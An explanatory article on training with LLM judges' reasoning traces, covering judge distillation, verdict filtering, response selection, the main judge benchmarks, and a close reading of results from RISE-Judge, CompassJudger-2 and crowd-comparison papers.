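# Training on LLM judges' reasoning: judge distillation, rejection sampling, and when they help

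## What is an LLM judge's reasoning trace, and how does it become training data?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the answers of other language models. Many chatbot requests, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key, so a simple program can't grade the answers, and paying people to read thousands of them is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the judgments of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Developers now use judges to rank models and to produce training data for them.

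Most judges write some reasoning before they decide. That text is the judge's trace (researchers also call it a critique, a rationale or a chain of thought), and the final output is its verdict: a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between answers. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, write the output as a pair, *y* = (*c*, *j*), where *c* is the critique and *j* the judgment, and note that a prompt can ask for *j* alone. An invented case looks like this:

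| | |
|---|---|
| Question | A coat costs £50. A shop takes 20% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. What does the coat cost now? |
| Answer A | The two discounts add up to 30%, and 30% of £50 is £15, so the coat now costs £35. |
| Answer B | £36. |
| Trace | Answer A shows its working but adds the discounts together. The second discount applies to the reduced price: 20% off £50 leaves £40, and 10% off £40 leaves £36. Answer B explains nothing but has the right price. |
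| Verdict | B |

A judge that skipped the arithmetic might well have preferred Answer A, which looks more helpful. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 made errors of this sort, sometimes on elementary problems that it solved when asked directly. They tested it on ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. The sample is tiny, but it shows that writing a trace can change the verdict.

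The usual prompt is short. *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a widely used version. It tells the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the answers, explain itself briefly, and then give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets. The brackets let a program extract the verdict and discard everything before it.

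The coat example uses pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, it sees a single answer and gives it a score, often from 1 to 5, or a pass or fail. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a listwise format for three or more answers. Pairwise judging picks up small differences better, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise judging needs only one judgment per answer, though Zheng and colleagues warn that the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

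### How researchers score a judge

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches an existing label. Some labels record human preferences, which are noisy because people disagree, so a judge that departs from such a label isn't always wrong. When *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first collected human ratings of how helpful answers were, agreement between annotators was 0.465, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the most disputed items raised it to 0.791.

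Other labels can be checked against a known answer or a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made the labels in *JudgeBench* by sampling several GPT-4o answers to hard questions with known solutions. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, their style reveals little about which is right, and the judge has to find the error. Checkable labels exist for maths, code and exam questions, but not for most of what people want from a travel post.

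Another weakness of accuracy on pairs is that judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same result both times in 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75%. These models are old, and the answers were hard to tell apart because they were so similar, but researchers have checked for position bias since.

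This led to a stricter measure, consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy (½ × ½), while a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% and 0%. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on ordinary accuracy, but well above it on consistent accuracy. Tan and colleagues use a slightly softer rule that also counts one correct verdict and one tie as correct.

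### Three ways to train a model

Three methods train a model on text and verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt *x* and an example text *y*, it adjusts the model to raise log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*. SFT does this for every text in the training data, with no way to mark one as worse than another.

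Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that SFT adjusts the model's next-token predictions, whereas preference methods compare whole responses and also show the model what to avoid.

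In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained is called the policy. It writes its own outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward can come from an answer key, an LLM judge, or a reward model, which usually outputs only a number.

### What the judge's output is for

A judge's output can become training data in three ways, and each keeps a different part of it.

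In **judge distillation**, a smaller model (the student) learns to write the trace and verdict produced by a larger one (the teacher). In the coat example, the student's prompt would contain the question and both answers, and its target would be the whole trace followed by "B". Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher and trained students with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 or 30,000 pairs of answers. The aim is a judge that is cheaper to run, and the natural test is how accurately the student judges.

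In **response selection**, the judge chooses which answers another model will train on. Zhang and colleagues collected four answers to each instruction, had GPT-4o compare them in pairs, and fine-tuned on the answer that won most often. The student learns to answer questions, and its training data contains no judgments. In the coat example, the training file would contain only the question and "£36".

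Response selection discards the trace. Two judges that pick the same answers produce identical training files, even if one wrote a page of careful analysis and the other a single letter. Better reasoning can help only if it changes which answer is selected, and with several candidates, a verdict can change without changing the top answer. A paper that reports richer traces and a better fine-tuned model has to show that the better reasoning changed the selections, because the traces might be richer only on questions where any judge would have made the same choice.

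In **training on critiques**, a model learns from the trace how to answer better. It might learn to write critiques of flawed answers, in the hope that learning to spot errors also helps it avoid them, or it might learn to produce a corrected answer after reading the critique. The content of the trace matters a great deal here. The sentence about the second discount covers the step that Answer A got wrong, and a model trained on a trace that reached "B" through bad arithmetic would learn bad arithmetic. The model is tested on how well it answers new questions, with no judging involved.

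### Two procedures called rejection sampling

Researchers use "rejection sampling" for two procedures in this area. Both generate several outputs, keep the good ones and fine-tune on them, but they differ in what they sample and in what determines which outputs are good.

**Verdict filtering** has the judge evaluate the same item several times and keeps only the traces whose verdict matches a known label. Xu and colleagues sampled four outputs per item from the model they were training, kept one of the correct ones at random, and dropped the item if all four were wrong. Their judge therefore learned from its own correct outputs, but the same filter also works on a teacher's traces. The filter checks the verdict but not the reasoning.

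**Response selection** samples answers and keeps the one the judge prefers. This sense of rejection sampling is closer to that of Lambert, who describes it as a way to combine a reward model with instruction tuning.

Verdict filtering checks the judge's verdicts against labels and produces data for training a judge. Response selection usually has no labels, so the judge's opinion is used instead, and its mistakes go directly into the training data for the answering model.

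### The benchmarks

Some benchmarks in this field test judges, and others test the models that answer questions. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the common judge tests, with 2,985 pairs of answers across chat, safety and reasoning. It was designed for reward models but also works for LLM judges. People verified its labels, but 105 of the chat pairs were selected by the gap between their MT-Bench ratings, so LLM grading partly determined which items were included. A successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), has more than two answers per prompt and uses human-written prompts that had not appeared in earlier test sets.

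*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer correct answers regardless of style. In one example, a wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat differs from the right one only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, then gave 4.66 to a wrong answer with an extra clause at the end. RM-Bench therefore includes each right and wrong answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every combination. It was created partly because scores on earlier benchmarks had correlated poorly with the quality of the models people went on to train. A judge benchmark measures agreement with labels on a fixed set of answers, not how a model turns out after training on the judge's choices.

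The names "HelpSteer" and "EvalBias" are ambiguous. HelpSteer is a series of datasets. The original had one annotator per answer, HelpSteer2 has at least three, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five per sample. Zhang and colleagues test judges on 519 items from HelpSteer2. "EvalBias" can mean either of two test sets, whose scores are not comparable. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) introduced EvalBiasBench, 80 handmade pairs in which the wrong answer has some feature that can mislead judges, such as greater length or an impressive-looking citation. Zhang and colleagues considered 80 too few, so they drew 1,000 items from the OffsetBias training data, for which GPT-4 and Claude 3 had written the bad answers.

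Judge benchmarks have also become easier for newer models. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found GPT-4o only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. A year later, Xu and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 84.9% consistent accuracy on JudgeBench and 93.8% on RM-Bench. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi-K3 scored 93.5% and 80.5% on JudgeBench under two conditions, and 83.6% and 99.7% on RM-Bench.

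MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test answering models, and LLM judges grade all three. This makes them weaker evidence for response selection, because if GPT-4o picks the training answers and a related model grades the benchmark, some of the gain may come from biases the two models share. The best-documented example is a preference for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. The paper's correction, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long, narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), runs every comparison in both orders to counter position bias. Researchers also test judges against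 the votes that Zheng and colleagues collected from human experts on MT-Bench answers. This test is usually called MT-Bench Human.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Whether a judge picks the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning | Human-verified labels |
| JudgeBench | Whether a judge can tell a right answer from a wrong one on 350 hard questions | Checkable labels |
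| RM-Bench | Whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in style | Human checks, unit tests and known answers |
| HelpSteer (2) | Whether a judge agrees with people's ratings of answers | Human ratings |
| EvalBias | Whether a judge resists wrong answers with tempting features | Labels fixed when the pairs were written |
| MT-Bench | How well a model answers 80 two-turn questions | LLM judge |
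| AlpacaEval 2 | How often a model's answers beat a baseline's on 805 instructions | LLM judge |
| Arena-Hard | How a model's answers compare with a baseline's on 500 difficult user prompts | LLM judge |

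## How is a judge distilled into a smaller model?

Judge distillation starts with answers that someone has already compared. A strong model judges the same answers, a program discards the judgments with the wrong verdict, and a smaller model learns to reproduce the rest. Recipes differ mainly in how they handle the wrong judgments.

### From labelled pairs to training examples

Distillation starts with a set of questions, each with two answers and a label for the better one. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a judge called RISE-Judge mainly from PRM800K, a set of maths solutions labelled step by step, and a public preference collection that includes HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias. If the better answer is usually longer, a student model can get the right verdicts from length alone, so they balanced the pairs to make the better answer equally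 likely to be longer or shorter. They also balanced the two sources of their correct maths solutions.

Next, the teacher judges each pair. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher and randomly varied its instructions, changing the judging criteria in a quarter of cases and writing 60% of the prompts in Chinese. Without such variation, the student may work only with the prompt it was trained on.

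Verdict filtering then removes every trace that ends in the wrong verdict, although some unsound traces still get through.

The both-order check applies the consistent accuracy standard to the teacher, keeping a pair only if the teacher judges it correctly in both orders. Without this check, a teacher that always chose the first answer would contribute traces in favor of answers it had picked because of their position.

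The surviving traces and verdicts become the student's targets. Yu and colleagues also mixed in about one ordinary chat example for every four judgments so the student wouldn't lose its other abilities.

### The training objectives

SFT is the most common way to train a judge, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. For a prompt *x*, a trace *c* and a verdict *j*, training minimises this loss:

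L_SFT = −log π(*c*|*x*) − log π(*j*|*x*, *c*)

Each term is a sum over tokens, so if the trace has 300 tokens and the verdict is a single letter, 300 of the 301 contributions come from the trace. The student can lower its loss a lot by learning how the teacher writes, without getting much better at telling good answers from bad ones. In training, it also gives its verdict after the teacher's trace, but in use it has to write its own trace and may make a mistake before it reaches the verdict.

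DPO compares two complete judgments of the same pair. Call the one with the correct verdict *y*⁺ and the other *y*⁻. In the coat example, *y*⁺ works through both discounts and ends in "B", while *y*⁻ praises Answer A for showing its working and ends in "A". The loss is:

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*))])

π₀ is the frozen copy of the starting model, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the student stays to the copy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two judgments' terms, so it can fall even while both judgments become less likely. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.1 and added the SFT loss on *y*⁺ with a weight of 0.2 to guard against over-optimisation.

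Reinforcement learning removes the need for a teacher's traces. *JURIST* (2026) trains small models to judge computer code by having them write their own reasoning and rewarding them when they choose correctly.

### What happens to the items the teacher gets wrong

If every attempt at an item ends in the wrong verdict, the filter leaves nothing to train on for that item. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Their models judged contracts rather than chatbot answers, deciding whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 statements. The training set had 7,191 items, each pairing a contract and a statement with a recorded verdict.

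Google's Gemma-4-31B and the student itself, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, both produced traces. Each model judged every item once. Gemma got 82.2% right and Qwen got 78.0%. Gemma then made 8 more attempts at each item it had gotten wrong, and Qwen made 32. The token counts below assume 312 tokens per trace, the median length in the final training set.

| | Samples | Items gained | Samples per item gained | Tokens written |
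|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 14,382 | 6,197 | 2.3 | 4.5 million |
| Retries | 60,952 | 741 | 82 | 19.0 million |
| Total | 75,334 | 6,938 | 10.9 | 23.5 million |

The retries raised coverage from 86.2% to 96.5% of the items, but they used four-fifths of the samples and added about a tenth of the final dataset. In total, sampling took 7,191 items × 10.5 samples per item × 312 tokens per sample ≈ 23.5 million tokens. That is about 3,400 tokens for each of the 6,938 traces kept, not counting the contracts the models had to read. Generating the traces took 6.8 GPU-hours, and training on them took 2.9. Judging each item in both orders would double the number of judgments.

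Comparing verdicts with labels takes almost no compute, but using another LLM to choose among the traces takes a lot. In a materials-science project, *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (2025) reported using about 46,400 tokens per accepted trace when an LLM judge selected the traces, and 23,200 without one.

Retries also let lucky guesses into the training data. With two possible verdicts, a teacher guessing at random has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

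Nayakanti and colleagues dropped the 253 items that neither model ever got right. These made up only 3.5% of the data, but 153 of them concerned three of the 17 statements, so the training set was short of examples where the task was hardest. A second student, trained on the recorded verdicts without traces, could use every item. It beat the first by 21 points on those three statements and by 8 points on the others. The missing items probably account for part of the difference, although the two students were also trained on different kinds of target.

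The alternative is to keep hard items for DPO, which needs one correct and one incorrect judgment of the same item. A model that sometimes fails on an item will supply both, but the item still drops out if every attempt is wrong. Keeping hard items is risky when the labels record human preferences, because a teacher may "fail" a pair whose label is a mistake, and the student then learns to argue for the worse answer.

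### The first distilled judges

The method took shape in 2023. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and removed judgments that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, which left 300,000 examples. They had no human labels to use for filtering. They described their 7-billion-parameter (7B) judge as comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it agreed with human labels 59.3% of the time, compared with 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. A 70B version reached 66.9%.

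Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher for JudgeLM, spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgments, or 4 cents each. The paper reports agreement above 90%, but this is agreement with GPT-4, the model JudgeLM had learned to imitate, so its claim to beat the 82% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between people is misleading. On PandaLM's human-labelled test, the 33B version scored 75.2%, still well above GPT-4. The size of the student mattered more than the amount of data. A 33B student trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 more often than a 7B student trained on 100,000 (85.4% against 83.7%).

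JudgeLM gave its scores before its reasons, so users could skip the reasons to save time, but the reasons couldn't improve the scores. To reduce position bias, Zhu and colleagues added copies of the training examples with the answers swapped and the judgment edited to match. In a small test, this raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%. With swapping, the teacher judges each pair once instead of twice, as in a both-order check, but its mistakes are copied too.

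Auto-J was an early case of verdict filtering. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) discarded GPT-4's comparisons when they disagreed with existing human labels, and trained on only 3,436 comparisons and 960 critiques of single answers. GPT-4 compared answers using handwritten criteria for 58 kinds of task. The student's prompts omitted these criteria, so it had to learn them from the traces. The 13B judge agreed with people in both orders of the answers on 55.0% of pairs, with ties allowed, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 42.7% for ChatGPT.

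For *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to write an answer that deserved a given score from 1 to 5, and then feedback explaining that score. This produced 100,000 examples covering 1,000 sets of scoring criteria, with the same number of examples for each score. Because GPT-4 started from the score, the verdict in its feedback always matched it, but there was no check that the answer deserved that score. They reported that the scores from their 13B judge, trained on these examples, had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4, when both were given scoring criteria and a reference answer.

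### RISE-Judge: easy pairs for SFT, hard pairs for DPO

Yu and colleagues split their data by whether GPT-4o could judge it. They first trained the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with SFT on 20,000 examples. GPT-4o wrote the judgments in these examples, using pairs that it got right in both orders. For the second stage, they had the student judge each pair that GPT-4o had failed six times, sorted these judgments by verdict, and trained the student on 20,000 DPO pairs.

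| Starting model | Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | DPO | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | SFT, then DPO | 92.7 |

Most of the improvement came from DPO. It added 5.0 points after SFT, whereas the full recipe beat DPO alone by only 0.9 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the student the form of a judgment and DPO makes its judgments more accurate.

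The experiment has confounds that the table doesn't show. The variant without SFT started from the Instruct model, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned. Its DPO pairs also seem to have come from the same pool as the others, written by the student after SFT, so its score of 91.8 may partly depend on the SFT stage it skipped. The second stage changed both the objective and the difficulty of the pairs, so the results don't separate how much of the 5 points came from seeing harder examples and how much from contrasting right judgments with wrong ones. Training a student by SFT on correct judgments of the hard pairs would have helped separate the two effects.

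Doubling the number of DPO pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 made no clear difference. The trained judge improved most over the original Instruct model in RewardBench's reasoning section, where the score rose from 87.5 to 98.8. Its score on ordinary chat stayed at 96.6.

### CompassJudger-2: extra weight on the verdict

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, addressed the imbalance in SFT by training separately on the verdict. Their teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, set out what the user wanted, the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, its reasoning and then its choice. For datasets with labels but no traces, they sampled eight judgments per item and kept the correct ones. The teacher also redid older public judgments, many of them by weaker models such as ChatGPT, and graded answers to exam and maths questions. In both cases they kept only the judgments that matched the known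 labels. They also added general instruction data to the training set.

The extra loss starts from reinforcement learning. Suppose a judgment earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. When every trace in the training set has already passed the filter, maximising the reward comes down to making the correct verdict more likely after each trace. SFT already does this, so adding the new term unchanged would simply count the verdict twice. Zhang and colleagues tried three modified versions and chose a margin loss:

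L_margin = max(0, γ − log π(*j*⁺|*x*, *c*) + log π(*j*⁻|*x*, *c*))

Here *j*⁺ is the correct verdict and *j*⁻ a wrong one. They set γ to 10, so the loss reaches zero only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as probable as the wrong one. The teacher writes the traces in advance and the student never samples its own, so this isn't reinforcement learning as described earlier, even though the derivation uses a reward.

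They compared the versions on a 7B student, using four benchmarks. These include JudgerBenchV2, whose labels come from a majority vote of three LLMs, and RMB, which tests whether judges can pick the better of two answers and the best of several.

| Benchmark | No extra loss | DPO-style loss | Temperature loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgerBenchV2 | 60.2 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| JudgeBench | 61.8 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
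| RMB | 68.1 | 66.4 | 67.8 | 73.9 |
| RewardBench | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Average | 69.9 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

The margin loss added 2.2 points on average, about two-thirds of it from RMB. The other two versions made almost no difference, so the result supports this particular loss more than the general idea of rewarding the verdict. The new data mattered far more, since ordinary SFT on it had already added 12.6 points to the 57.3 average of the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

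Removing the rejection-sampled judgments clearly hurt judging, mostly on RMB, while removing the general instruction data barely affected it. The first result doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, though, because removing those judgments also left the student with fewer examples. A fairer test would have replaced them with the same number of unfiltered judgments.

Larger students gained much less. The 32B version of CompassJudger-2 averaged 73.3, 2.5 points above the untrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It improved on RewardBench and JudgeBench but slipped slightly on the other two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar split when they tested the 32B RISE-Judge. It again scored 92.7 on RewardBench, but it scored below the untrained model on JudgerBenchV2 (56.4 against 63.0) and RMB (73.7 against 75.0). They were testing a competitor, partly on their own benchmark, but their own judge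 shows the same pattern. Distillation brought the 7B student close to the level of a general model several times its size, whereas the 32B student was nearly at that level before training.

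## Do better critiques train better small judges?

RISE-Judge and CompassJudger-2 improved their students by changing the training objective and the choice of data. Another option is to improve the teacher's traces, on the theory that students learn more from traces that cover more detail. In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues trained students on the same preference data with either ordinary or more detailed traces. The more detailed traces raised the average score in all four comparisons, but by less than 2 points in three of them. Tripling the number of ordinary traces raised it by 2.6 points for one student and 4.5 for the other.

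### How crowd comparison works

A judge that sees only two answers may consider only one obvious difference between them. Crowd comparison has it compare each answer with several others, one at a time.

1. A range of models, from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o, write extra answers to the question. These are the "crowd". Weak models are welcome because the aim is variety.
2. The judge compares each crowd answer with Answer A, and separately with Answer B, writing a trace and a verdict each time.
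3. The method keeps the comparisons that A or B lost, and GPT-4o-mini deletes the verdicts from them.
4. The judge compares A with B. Its prompt includes up to 16 of the edited comparisons as background, with an instruction not to mention them.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to identify the sentiment of the tweet "I'm so thankful for all the wonderful people in my life". Answer A says it is positive and cites the words "grateful" and "amazing experiences", neither of which appears in the tweet. Answer B is the single word "Positive". With the ordinary prompt, the judge chose A and praised it for highlighting "thankful" and "wonderful people", which A never mentions. When the judge compared A with a crowd answer that also explained its label, it found that A's evidence was made up. With that comparison in the prompt, it chose B.

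### What the crowd does for the teacher

Zhang and colleagues first tested crowd comparison as a prompting method, with no training. These are GPT-4o's scores:

| Method | RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench Human | JudgeBench | EvalBias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 85.2 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 73.6 |
| Prompt asking for a very long trace | 86.9 | 67.3 | 81.8 | 63.5 | 70.5 | 74.0 |
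| Prompt listing 16 criteria | 87.3 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Majority vote of 16 judgments | 87.9 | 68.9 | 82.4 | 68.6 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Crowd comparison | 91.8 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 85.0 | 80.3 |

Half of the 6.7-point gain comes from EvalBias, which tests resistance to tempting wrong answers. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is 4.2 points. Four other judge models also improved, by 3.5 points (Qwen2.5-32B) to 8.7 points (Qwen2.5-72B).

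Majority vote is a fairer baseline than ordinary judging, which makes only one judgment per pair. Crowd comparison beats majority vote by 3.6 points. Even this baseline favors the crowd method, which also has to generate the crowd answers and usually has to make more comparisons than it keeps.

Most of the benefit comes from having a crowd at all. With 16 comparisons chosen at random and their verdicts left in, GPT-4o averaged 78.6. Keeping only comparisons that A or B lost raised the average to 79.2, as did deleting the verdicts from a random selection. Doing both raised it to 80.3, while keeping only comparisons that A or B won lowered it to 76.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that a judge often says little about an answer it prefers, beyond calling it correct, but lists the faults of one it rejects. The gain from choosing losses is less reliable than the gain from having a crowd. With eight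 comparisons instead of 16, choosing losses beat random selection by only 0.2 points.

### What the students learned

For the distillation experiment, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers from Tulu 3, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4o judge them with and without crowd comparisons. They used SFT to train two small models on the resulting traces. The training data included only the final traces, not the crowd comparisons GPT-4o had used.

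| Student | Traces | Examples | RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench Human | JudgeBench | EvalBias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 10,000 | 66.8 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 60.1 | 34.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Crowd | 10,000 | 69.7 | 58.6 | 72.7 | 66.4 | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 30,000 | 72.5 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 50.4 | 46.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Crowd | 30,000 | 70.0 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 61.1 |
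| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 10,000 | 68.1 | 55.6 | 70.7 | 50.2 | 38.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Crowd | 10,000 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 71.3 | 49.8 | 40.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 30,000 | 71.4 | 56.2 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 54.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Crowd | 30,000 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 74.9 | 50.1 | 57.1 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both | 60,000 | 74.1 | 60.7 | 76.6 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 |

With 30,000 examples, the crowd traces added 0.8 points for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 4.5% to 5.6% for Qwen, but no comparison between ordinary and crowd traces in the table produces that figure. The numbers match the effect of going from 10,000 to 30,000 examples, which added 4.5 points with ordinary traces and 5.6 with crowd traces. The paper also describes the crowd traces as better on all five benchmarks, but that is true only for Llama with 10,000 examples.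 With 30,000, the crowd traces lowered Llama's RewardBench score by 2.5 points.

Differences this small could be partly chance. JudgeBench has 350 items and HelpSteer2 has 519, so a single score on either has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. The difference between two students' five-benchmark averages has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points if their mistakes are independent, and probably a little less in practice because they answer the same items. Llama's gain of 0.8 points is less than one standard error, and Qwen's gain of 1.9 is less than two. The table gives only one result per student, so it doesn't show how much scores would vary if the training were repeated.

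Still, scores on HelpSteer2 and EvalBias improved in all four comparisons. The crowd helped GPT-4o most on EvalBias, raising its score by 16.5 points, but the students gained only 1.8 to 4.5 points there. Even the Llama student trained on 30,000 crowd traces scored 50.7, about what it would get by guessing.

JudgeBench is the exception. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 30,000 examples, Llama's score fell by about 10 points with ordinary traces and 16 with crowd traces, ending near 50 both times. This fall explains why Llama's average with crowd traces was no higher at 30,000 examples than at 10,000. Qwen stayed near 50 until the mixed run. Consistent accuracy would have shown whether these students were guessing or always choosing the same position.

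GPT-4o itself gained 4.1 points on JudgeBench from the crowd, so its traces probably identified more errors, but the students didn't learn to find errors for themselves. Consistent with this, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *JudgeLRM* that SFT produced smaller gains on judging tasks where more of the items required reasoning.

### Better reasoning or fewer wrong verdicts?

The crowd traces probably also contain fewer wrong verdicts. Zhang and colleagues don't mention filtering out traces with wrong verdicts, so GPT-4o's mistakes presumably stayed in both training sets. If GPT-4o was wrong as often on the training pairs as on the benchmarks, about 26% of the ordinary traces and 20% of the crowd traces ended in the wrong verdict. That difference alone might explain a gain of a point or two. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, an experiment would have to use only pairs that GPT-4o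 judged correctly both with and without the crowd.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, came closer to this. They applied verdict filtering to several traces per pair. One set of students trained on a random choice of the surviving traces, and another on those that scored highest on a measure called R*:

R* = (average probability of the trace's tokens) × (average probability of the verdict's tokens)

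The probabilities come from the teacher, so a trace scores well if the teacher was confident in both its reasoning and its conclusion. Compared with the untrained models, random correct traces raised RewardBench scores by 10.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.3 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 6.5 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Choosing the traces by R* added another 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 points, respectively. Among traces with correct verdicts, picking the highest-scoring ones therefore made little difference. But R* measures confidence, and the teacher can be confident in a shallow trace, so the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from traces that examine the answers more thoroughly.

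### The mixed training set and the starting model

The best student scored 66.7 after training on a mix of 30,000 ordinary and 30,000 crowd traces. Compared with the student trained only on crowd traces, it had twice as many examples, twice as many training steps and two styles of judgment to learn from, any of which could explain its 3.7-point gain. Training on 60,000 crowd traces, or on 15,000 of each kind, would have separated the effect of the mixture from the effect of quantity. About 60% of the gain comes from JudgeBench, where the score rose from 50.1 to 61.6. JudgeBench scores are erratic elsewhere in the table, so it's hard to attribute that rise to the mixture.

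The paper's prompting results include Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which averaged 66.1 with the ordinary prompt and 72.9 with the crowd. Comparing these scores with the students' doesn't show that training on 30,000 traces made the model worse, because the students started from the Base version and the paper gives no score for that version before training.

Without any judge training, the ready-made Instruct model did about as well as the best student, which matters to anyone choosing a small judge. Zhang and colleagues instead compare their students with older distilled judges such as JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, which averaged between 27.8 and 51.0. Beating these judges is little evidence of the traces' quality, because they started from weaker models and some were a poor fit for the test. The first Prometheus, for example, had learned to score single answers. It got 9.3% on JudgeBench,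 so far below guessing that it probably often failed to give a usable verdict.

### What makes a trace better?

Zhang and colleagues measured trace quality in two ways. They had a GPT-4o model break each trace into separate points and counted them. They also estimated coverage, the share of the candidate answers that the trace discusses, using the attention weights of BART, a small language model. These weights show how strongly BART links each word of one text to each word of another. A word in an answer counted as covered if its link to the trace was above 0.3. Crowd traces had more points and higher coverage on every benchmark.

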